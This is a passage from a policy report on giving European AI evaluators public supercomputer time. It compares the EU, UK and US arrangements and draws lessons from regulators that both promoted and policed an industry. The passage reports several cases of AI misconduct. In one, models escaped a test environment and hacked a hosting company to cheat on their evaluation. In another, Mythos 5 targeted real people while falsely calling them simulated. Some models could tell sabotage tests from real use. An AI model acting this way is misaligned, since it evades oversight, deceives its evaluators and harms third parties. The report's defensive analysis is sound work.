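|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous knowledge | 10,000 questions, 2,000 tokens each | 18 |
| Long hacking tasks | 1,000 tasks, 10 attempts each, 2 million tokens per attempt | 17,800 |
| Search for a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations | 30 million conversations, 2,000 tokens each | 53,300 |
| Training a 30-billion-parameter model with and without suspect data | 2 runs, 10 trillion tokens each | 2.5 million |

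The hacking tasks would occupy two servers for 46 days. Finishing them in five days would take about 150 chips. The search for rare behaviour requires 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour occurred once in 100,000 conversations, 300,000 would be enough, and the test would take about 530 GPU-hours.

Training a model twice, once with virology papers and once without, would be the most direct way to find out whether leaving them out makes the model less dangerous. This would take far more computing than other evaluations, and more than seven months at MareNostrum 5's monthly limit. Few evaluators could afford it without public support, so this kind of research is the strongest argument for using a public supercomputer.

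Fine-tuning all of a large model's parameters takes many chips for a short time. A common training method uses up to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model this way could fill the memory of 200 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on 100 million tokens would take about two hours on those chips. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need far fewer chips, and criminals would probably use those, so evaluators should test them as well.

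Getting access in time is a bigger problem than capacity. A university that missed a deadline of EuroHPC's science call by a day could wait three months to test a model that anyone can already download. EuroHPC could avoid this delay by setting aside a few servers for evaluation. Sixteen chips would be about 0.05% of the chips in its working supercomputers in January 2026, and even 200 would be less than 1%.

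The developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a bad evaluation result after release mainly helps others prepare. Hospitals could fix the weaknesses the model found in a simulated network, and governments would know what to expect from the next model.

Testing before release would be more useful, and EuroHPC is well placed to arrange it. The Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build an open-source model covering all 24 EU languages. The consortium will train the model on EuroHPC's computers, so evaluators wouldn't have to move the weights. The model would fit on five chips at the competition's minimum size of 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. EuroHPC could require the model to pass an evaluation before it grants the consortium more computing time, or at least require the consortium to leave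 several weeks for tests before publishing the weights.

EuroHPC shouldn't carry out that evaluation itself, since it has a stake in the model's success. AI Factory staff, who are used to getting software to run on hundreds of chips, could help outside evaluators set up the model. But designing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes a biologist and probably a security clearance. The EU is also trying to improve the tests. CORDIS's research call *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* acknowledges that existing methods often miss some of what these models can do.

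### Compliance tools at the Gigafactories

The Gigafactories' ready-made AI services, called Layer 3, include compliance tools that could help a town hall that runs a chatbot. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as WSGR Data Advisor explains. A compliance tool could check that this notice appears and keep a record for auditors. If the chatbot gave a resident wrong advice about a benefit, the auditors could use the record to find out which model answered and what the resident asked.

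Complete records of this kind don't show whether the underlying model could help someone attack the town's water supply. The chatbot's builders may never have asked it about such an attack, so the records would contain no answer to examine.

Layer 3 could still be a convenient place for safety evaluations because the operator hosts the models itself. Evaluators could test the same copy that public offices use, with its filters on and off, and repeat the tests after every update. They would need only a small part of the computing time that public bodies buy. In the earlier example of a large site, 1% of the 200 million GPU-hours bought over five years would be 400,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 22 tests the size of the hacking tasks above. Public buyers would have to plan for this use when they agree the contract for each phase.

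### The testing structures that Article 84 requires

National authorities need help with products already on sale. If doctors complained that the X-ray tool missed fractures, a market surveillance authority might lack the images and specialists to check. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" for such cases. The European Commission's *Article 84* gives these structures the tasks of the EU testing facilities that exist for other products, including testing at an authority's request. They also give independent technical advice to the Commission, the Board and national authorities.

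The EU began preparing for Union Testing Facilities in AI in 2024 with a call for a pilot project. According to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the call offered €1.5 million for a single project. The winner was to pilot the testing of AI systems, train officials, and recommend the staff and equipment a permanent facility would need. The call, whose text Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* reproduces, closed in May 2024. It is unclear what the pilot has produced.

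The Commission does not appear to have designated any structure as of early December 2026. In other sectors, it invites applications and then designates the successful applicants in an implementing decision. The European Commission's *Personal protective equipment (PPE) and Pyrotechnic Articles and Explosives for Civil Uses* describes one such call, with a deadline in October 2026 and room for at most two facilities. If the Commission follows the same procedure for AI, applicants will have to compete before any structure can start work. The duties for most high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and authorities will want somewhere to send suspicious products soon afterwards.

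A supercomputing centre working with a testing laboratory would be a natural candidate to host safety evaluations. The centres that run MareNostrum 5, Leonardo and LUMI have taken part in the EU's sandbox project EUSAiR, according to ALLAI's *EUSAiR*, and a laboratory such as France's LNE knows how to measure a medical product's errors. But LNE also helps companies prepare for the AI Act. If an authority asked it to investigate a product it had advised on, another laboratory would have to take the case, which is a good reason to designate more than one structure.

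On their own, Article 84 structures would contribute little to evaluating the most capable models, because their main job is to check finished products for national authorities. The Commission could also ask them for advice on a general-purpose model.

### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The Commission's cybersecurity action plan of 7 July 2026 comes closest to creating a European evaluator of advanced models. In it, the Commission promises a dedicated call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models" that must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks. The new body would test models' capabilities and developers' safeguards, and would give the authorities early warning of risks. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the body should be operational in 2027.

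The plan gives no budget for this capacity and names no operator. The €200 million in EU funding it mentions is for developing AI-powered cybersecurity tools and protecting AI from attack. A body that has to hire specialists and win developers' trust will be hard to set up within a year of an unfunded announcement, so the 2027 date looks optimistic.

The new body's evaluations would help developers meet the Code of Practice, but they would not certify compliance with the AI Act. The Commission describes the body as a European option for companies that need an outside evaluator, which suggests that developers could also choose another one. The plan doesn't specify who would pay. If developers paid, the body could have trouble also working for the AI Office, because the Commission must consider experts' recent contracts with AI providers before appointing them. Public funding would avoid this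 conflict and let the body test models without a developer's request, at least when the weights were public.

The same plan announces a separate testing platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to develop by the end of 2026. A power company could use it to test how well a model spots intruders in a simulated grid. Participants bring their own access to a model, pay their own costs and choose their own methods. The Commission says the platform is not for evaluating compliance with the AI Act. However, an evaluator would need simulated networks like the platform's, known as cyber ranges, to test a model's ability to attack. Sharing them would save the new body from building its own.

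The plan gives AI Factories only a loose role. The Commission and the Member States "will aim to make available" their computing capacity for testing, training and running advanced models that strengthen cybersecurity. Unlike most of the plan's actions, this one has no date, and it concerns using AI for defence. The plan does not assign the evaluation capacity to an AI Factory or reserve GPU-hours for it. Applicants for the coming call could include a Factory in their consortium, and would have good reason to do so for open-weight models.

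### Whether a shared machine is secure enough

Scientific supercomputers are designed to be open to many users. Hundreds of research groups log in from their own universities, run their own programs and often store files on the same system. In May 2020, intruders used login details stolen from users to break into research supercomputers in several European countries, and at some sites they mined cryptocurrency. ARCHER, Britain's national machine in Edinburgh, and several German centres cut off their users while they investigated.

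An intruder who mines cryptocurrency wastes computing time, but one who got far enough into a machine holding an unreleased model could copy its weights. A trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, and in theory less than two seconds over the 5-terabit-per-second connection that EuroHPC expects at a Gigafactory. The single sign-in for several EuroHPC machines could also make a stolen account more valuable.

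Operators can reduce the risk a good deal by putting evaluations on servers that no one else uses, keeping the weights encrypted, and requiring two people to approve any transfer. They can also limit how fast data leaves the secure zone. At 100 megabits per second, the same model would take 22 hours to copy, which would give staff time to notice. Evaluators mainly need to export test results, which are much smaller, so the limit would hardly slow them down.

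At the Gigafactories, separate zones and confidential computing would add barriers. But the sites don't have to meet the standard for classified information, and an unreleased model from a leading laboratory could attract the same foreign intelligence services that classified files do. Developers would have good reason to refuse to send their weights there as long as evaluators can work on the developers' own servers.

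Evaluators also have to keep the model from escaping the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure one. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. If that happened on a shared supercomputer, the nearest targets would be the other users, some of whom may be working with patients' data. A cyber test therefore needs servers with no connection to the internet or to the rest of the machine. This applies to open-weight models too, even though their weights are already public and don't need protecting from theft.

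An isolated zone of a few dozen servers would be enough for most of these tests. EuroHPC has a reason to build one even if no American company uses it, because EUROPA's unreleased weights will be on a EuroHPC supercomputer throughout training and EuroHPC will have to protect them.

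## How Britain and the United States pair public computing with evaluation

Britain gives its government evaluators priority on public supercomputers. The United States has far larger public machines, but most of its evaluators work outside the agencies that run them. In both countries, the developer decides whether evaluators can test a model before its release.

### Britain's computers and how to get time on them

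The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a pair of British supercomputers that researchers and companies can use free of charge. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100, so the machine has less than a quarter of JUPITER's capacity. The second computer, Zenith, is in Cambridge. In 2026 it replaced Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel chips and supported more than 350 research projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Zenith uses recent AMD chips and is part of a £36 million investment that should increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

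The British government expects to have spent about £350 million on the Bristol and Cambridge sites by 2030. It has also promised an extra £1 billion to expand the country's public AI computing twentyfold by then. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI alone would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a large Gigafactory must have at full size.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per project |
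|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Newcomers and teams testing their code | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing a product | Up to 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000 |
| AI open access call (closed by late September 2026) | Projects in priority areas of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Start-ups that this £500 million government fund supports | Up to 1 million |

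The last route covers only Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, or about two months of Isambard-AI's capacity. Even the call's largest award would provide only about a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, at the H100 speed assumed earlier.

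If the X-ray start-up were British, it could begin with a Gateway award and then apply for Rapid Access, neither of which has a closing date. For the Innovator route, UKRI, the national research funding body, expected applicants to have used Gateway already. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and held back most of the GPU-hours until the project had proved feasible. This trial was a check on efficiency, but UKRI could also ask for safety test results before releasing the remaining hours.

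Assessors of Innovator proposals considered "ethical and responsible research issues", according to Startup Mag. EuroHPC's published criteria for companies include nothing similar. However, the Innovator assessors also considered factors such as a project's scope and its need for computing time, so an otherwise strong proposal could probably succeed despite a weak answer on ethics.

The best Innovator proposals had priority for GPU-hours, and mid-ranked proposals could receive them partly by lottery. UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the final decisions. The lottery gives UKRI the fair comparison group that the EU's FFplus programme lacks, provided UKRI later contacts the losers as well as the winners.

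### What the AI Security Institute does with public machines

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the same department. It tests leading models before and after release, and it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI.

AISI also has "priority access" to AIRR and Britain's exascale programme, which is meant to provide a still larger supercomputer. Together the programmes are worth more than £1.5 billion, but in describing its access AISI doesn't say how many GPU-hours it gets or who has to wait when it and another user want the same chips. Most evaluations would not disturb other users much. The long hacking test estimated earlier, at 17,800 GPU-hours, would occupy a tenth of Isambard-AI for about 33 hours. Priority therefore matters mainly because it lets evaluators start at once, which is important when a developer gives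 them a model only a few weeks before release.

The clearest documented case of AISI research on a public machine concerns open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and the non-profit group EleutherAI, tested whether a model is safer if it never learns about biological threats. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on a filtered version. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", which cut about 8% of the documents from the main training stage. A milder version used a small AI model to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones.

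To simulate an attack, the researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

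Training a model with and without suspect data is the experiment that best justifies using a public supercomputer, and this study did a small version of it. However, only the attacks ran on Isambard. By the usual rule of thumb, training one of these models takes about 16,000 GPU-hours, while the longest attack takes about nine. Even 100 attacks would need less than a tenth of the computing used to train one model. The study therefore shows that a public machine is useful for testing safeguards, but not that AISI depends on one for its most compute-intensive work.

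AISI has also given other researchers access to Isambard, including O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studies how to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour along with useful behaviour. They first trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially labelled setting. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice under that label and tested it without the label. The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the label but not trained on the documents. Misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. A much simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give bad advice, worked at least as well. The gains from training on the documents also did not carry over reliably to a smaller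 and a larger model.

A company might have had little reason to pay for or publish this mixed result. Researchers who get public computing time can report that a promising idea works less well than a cheaper one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also received Isambard time, directly from the Bristol centre. It reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9% by adding more text about well-behaved AI to the training data.

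AISI supports outside research with commercial computing as well as public machines. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI behave as intended, offers up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud, according to the UK government.

### What AISI can and cannot require

AISI has tested closed models as well. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One was an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AISI found initial evidence that this version did not tend to sabotage the research. When asked, though, it could tell the sabotage tests from real use, so it might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

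The published account doesn't identify the computers used. AISI probably sent its questions to the developers' servers, as outside evaluators of closed models usually do. AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This matters because a plan to hide something may appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer.

AISI could not have insisted on the same access to both companies' models, because it has no legal power to demand access or block a release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. A bill on advanced AI could make evaluations mandatory, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026. Anthropic therefore broke no British rule when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, and AISI's priority on Isambard did not help it get access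 to the model.

Despite its funding and experienced staff, AISI had a serious failure in July 2026, when models took unauthorised actions during its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people while wrongly stating that they were simulated characters in the test, according to UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). AISI has since worked on the security of its evaluations, including how it isolates and monitors models. A less experienced team at an AI Factory would have at least as much trouble containing such a model, which is another reason to keep hacking tests off a shared supercomputer.

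### America's public computers

The closest American equivalent to AIRR is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. In 2023 a government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, but the pilot has been much smaller. Safe and trustworthy AI was among its first research priorities, so it could support studies like the one on filtered training data. It doesn't evaluate models for the government.

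The biggest public machines belong to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Aurora, near Chicago, has 63,744 Intel AI chips from the same family as the 1,024 in Dawn. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the department to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up scientific discovery. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Like the AI Factories, the Genesis Mission mainly serves science and industry.

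The laboratories also employ people who design and maintain nuclear weapons and who have security clearances and secure computers. These staff can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. No AI Factory advertises this skill. In November 2024 the government's AI evaluators set up a task force with defence and health agencies and ten of the laboratories to test models for national security risks. In June 2026 Trump told the energy secretary, together with defence and intelligence officials, to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. This could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

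### Who tests American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, holds most of the formal agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk reported.

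Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They can decline to provide such versions.

CAISI appears to have far less money than AISI. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, about an eighth of AISI's current annual budget. NIST is building a shared testing platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

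In June 2026 Trump gave a second agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), a leading role. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

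Thirty days is long enough to run demanding tests. The 17,800 GPU-hour hacking test would need only about 25 chips to finish in that time. But 30 days may be too short for evaluators to also examine the results, ask the developer about surprises and perhaps repeat the tests after a fix. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too brief to identify some risks and that major developers could choose not to take part. It also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources the tests would have.

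The US administration finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House did not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results, and it had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so the public cannot tell which models the agency has tested.

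The order and the public summaries of CAISI's agreements also don't specify whose computers run the tests. CAISI could use the developer's servers for unclassified questions. The NSA can't do that with classified questions, because a company's ordinary servers would then hold secret material. The agency would need a copy of the model on a government machine or in a cloud approved for classified work. The Energy Department's laboratories could provide the machine, but the order does not give them that job.

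The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already funds them.

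The US government's access to models for testing is less voluntary in practice than under the formal rules. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may agree to a "voluntary" test to avoid harsher action, but it has no published procedure to rely on, as it would under the AI Act.

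### The three systems compared

| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI chips | 30,324 in EuroHPC's machines (January 2026) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | 63,744 in Aurora alone |
| Who grants computing time | EuroHPC and the host countries | UKRI and the science department | National Science Foundation for NAIRR, Energy Department for its laboratories |
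| Main evaluators | AI Office | AISI | CAISI, and the NSA for hacking |
| Their resources | 36 people in the evaluation unit | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024 |
| Public computing for evaluators | No reserved time | Priority access | No announced reserve |
| Access to closed models | Compulsory when the AI Office requests it under the AI Act | Voluntary | Voluntary |
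| Are evaluators separate from those who grant time? | Yes, but the Commission runs one and helps govern the other | Separate teams, same department | Mostly separate agencies |

Of the three, only the EU can legally compel a developer to give evaluators access to a model, fine it for refusing and order it to withdraw a dangerous model. The EU is also the only one with a general rule that developers must notify the authorities when training passes a computing threshold.

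The EU lacks AISI's priority access to public computers and its experience testing models before release. It also has no equivalent of the American weapons laboratories, because national governments hold most of Europe's classified expertise. France, for example, has its own nuclear weapons scientists, but the AI Office can't simply order them to test a model.

Priority access would be the easiest of these to copy, because EuroHPC could set aside a few servers without changing the AI Act. Building a staff like AISI's would take longer, but AISI's annual budget of roughly €76 million is less than the €100 million the EU offers for the first phase of one medium-sized Gigafactory. A budget similar to AISI's would be a reasonable starting point for the evaluation body that the Commission has promised for 2027. Recruitment could be harder than funding, because the new body would compete for staff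 with AISI, CAISI and the AI companies.

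## Whether one body should both promote and police AI

Money and staff would not make the evaluation body planned for 2027 independent, because the European Commission, which intends to set it up, also funds European AI models and wants them to succeed.

### How promotion can weaken oversight

Suppose the staff of an AI Factory learn that a start-up's model gives dangerous advice. If they stop the project, they lose a user and a possible success story, and the harm they prevented won't appear in any statistics. Even honest staff might let it continue, by giving the company the benefit of the doubt or putting off an awkward test until after the launch.

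A government that has invested in a site also wants to keep it full. At €2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 4,000 chips, a tenth of a large Gigafactory at its opening size, would pay about €70 million a year. The Public Governance Body that might have to turn this customer away represents the public funders that committed money to the site. If it refused the customer, those funders might have to explain to voters why the chips were idle.

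Promoters also have a reason to care about safety, since a serious accident can ruin a young industry. But the benefits of approving a project appear quickly, while an accident may never happen, or may happen when someone else is in charge.

### Where the two roles meet in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the AI Office both jobs. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it must also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. It is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital technology, and its operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, so evaluations compete with AI projects for the same funds. The office also helps companies access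 AI Factories, testing facilities and sandboxes, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

The EU already separates the two roles to some extent. EuroHPC is a separate legal entity and grants computing time without involving the AI Office's enforcement staff. But the Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's Governing Board and will have representatives on every Public Governance Body, so the same leadership influences both roles.

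The EUROPA consortium will train a model on EuroHPC's computers that will probably cross the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If it does, the AI Office will have to decide whether to investigate a project that the Commission, its parent institution, selected. A bad result would embarrass the Commission. An American developer, meanwhile, might complain that its regulator was funding a competitor, and even a well-deserved fine could then look like protectionism.

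The Commission also proposes changes to the rules it enforces. The explanatory memorandum to its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act begins with the aims of strengthening competitiveness and reducing the regulatory burden. The standards were late, which was a good reason to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, but outsiders find it harder to trust that reason from an institution that also wants the industry to grow.

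### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar pair of jobs. A 1954 law required it to encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from radiation, while it continued to run the nuclear weapons programme. The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build an unfamiliar type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo.

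According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before they started the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit so early, but said waiting might delay "a very important program". *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cooling fault later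 melted two of the reactor's fuel assemblies, although no radiation escaped.

Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the safety advisers permanent legal status, made their reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Congress had attached them to a bill that provided government insurance for reactor owners.

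The AEC survived for another 17 years, but public distrust grew. Walker and Wellock point out that the agency's staff often imposed safety requirements against the industry's wishes. Critics gave it little credit for this, and one compared its double role to letting a fox guard a henhouse. An agency that both promotes and regulates a technology can therefore lose public trust even when much of its regulation is sound.

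In October 1974, President Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate administration took over research and development. Safety was not the only motive for the split, since President Nixon had asked Congress during the oil crisis for an agency that could license reactors faster.

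The split made it harder for officials who wanted more reactors to overrule the safety staff, but the staff's habits changed more slowly. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission, the Kemeny Commission, investigated. It found in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident with several safety issues unresolved. A serving NRC commissioner told the Kemeny Commission that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

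The accident seems to have changed the NRC more than the split did. The agency began stationing two inspectors at every nuclear plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Construction also slowed. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13. Utilities had begun ordering fewer reactors before the accident, so stricter regulation was not the only cause of the industry's decline. But a regulator whose only job is safety gains little from approving a project quickly, even though delays are costly.

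Separating regulation from promotion also didn't protect the NRC from political pressure. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed how it regulated. In January 2025, after Congress told it to revise its mission, the NRC adopted a mission statement that includes "enabling" the use of nuclear technology. President Trump then ordered it to rewrite its regulations, and his administration dismissed one of its commissioners. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing, but they warn that sweeping changes could damage public confidence in the NRC.

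### The aviation regulator

Congress changed the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate without splitting the agency. A 1958 law had required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Critics attacked this dual mandate after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

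That October, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation but left a weaker version in place. The current U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still directs the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". Congress added the words "safety of" in 1996. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, said a note in the legislation disclaimed any intent to change how the agency worked. Her remark is weak evidence because it comes from a PBS text that someone copied into an online forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, but it fits the wording of the law.

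The FAA's new mission statement did not prevent a later failure of oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA delegated part of the safety approval to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and changing the agency's mission could not change that. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) concludes that regulators face intense pressure to hand their duties to private companies. The AI Office could have the same difficulty if it comes to depend on evaluators whom developers choose and pay.

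### The offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service leased American seabed to oil companies, collected money from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

Six years before the spill, a consultant warned that the device for stopping blowouts might not work in deep water, but the MMS required no changes (The Denver Post, *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight*, 2010). Some MMS employees had also accepted gifts from companies they regulated.

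By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the MMS into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The Gulf has had no spill on that scale since, but such spills are rare. If one happened every 40 years on average, there would be about a 69% chance of none in 15 years even without the reform. The department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, so any fall in risk might have come from those changes.

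In July 2026 the Interior Department reunited leasing and safety. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, although their staff already worked at the same locations. It also argues that operational failures by companies, rather than the structure of the MMS, were the main cause of the 2010 disaster.

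The argument about companies is unconvincing, because a safety regulator exists to catch their failures before people die. The argument about duplication is better, and the order tells the new agency to expand its inspection programme. But the administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators see risks for safety oversight. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the government's response to the spill, told E&E News in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that in a combined agency "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm".

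### The case for keeping the roles together

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan challenges the view that conflicting missions explain the oil spill, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. One reason for caution is that people usually examine an agency's structure after something has gone wrong, so they hear little about agencies that combine two missions without a disaster. And the NRC failed at Three Mile Island even though it had a single mission.

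The recruitment problem of 1957 also applies to AI, since two public bodies would compete for the few people who can test an advanced model. Evaluators could also get help more easily from an AI Factory's engineers if both worked for the same organisation.

Duplicate machines are a smaller problem than they seem. At the earlier estimate of €30,000 to €50,000 per chip, including a share of the building, an evaluator could have its own 200-chip cluster for €6 million to €10 million. Only experiments that train whole models, such as the comparison of models trained with and without virology papers, would need a larger cluster. Finishing that comparison in a month would take about 3,500 chips. Evaluators should borrow a cluster of that size, because it would cost more than €100 million to buy and might be little used afterwards.

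A regulator can learn things from contact with an industry that it would not learn from documents. According to Carrigan, supporters of the US Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks argued that it gave the central bank useful information for monetary policy and emergency lending. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under the Fed's supervision.

A regulator can get much of this knowledge without promoting anyone. The NRC's resident inspectors observe a nuclear plant's work every day but are not responsible for selling its electricity. Since December 2025, NRC staff have also been able to observe parts of the Energy Department's approval process for new reactors, if the company involved agrees. AI Office staff could likewise observe EUROPA's training without helping to decide how many GPU-hours the consortium gets.

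A regulator that thinks only about safety may also undervalue the benefits of what it delays. In his order, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. In AI, an overcautious authority could keep a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals. Someone has to weigh those benefits against the risks. Evaluators can report what a model does and leave elected politicians or a licensing authority to make that decision in public.

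### Four designs and what they cost

The EU could separate the roles in several ways, and some need much less money and legislation than others. The costs below use the earlier assumption of €2 per GPU-hour.

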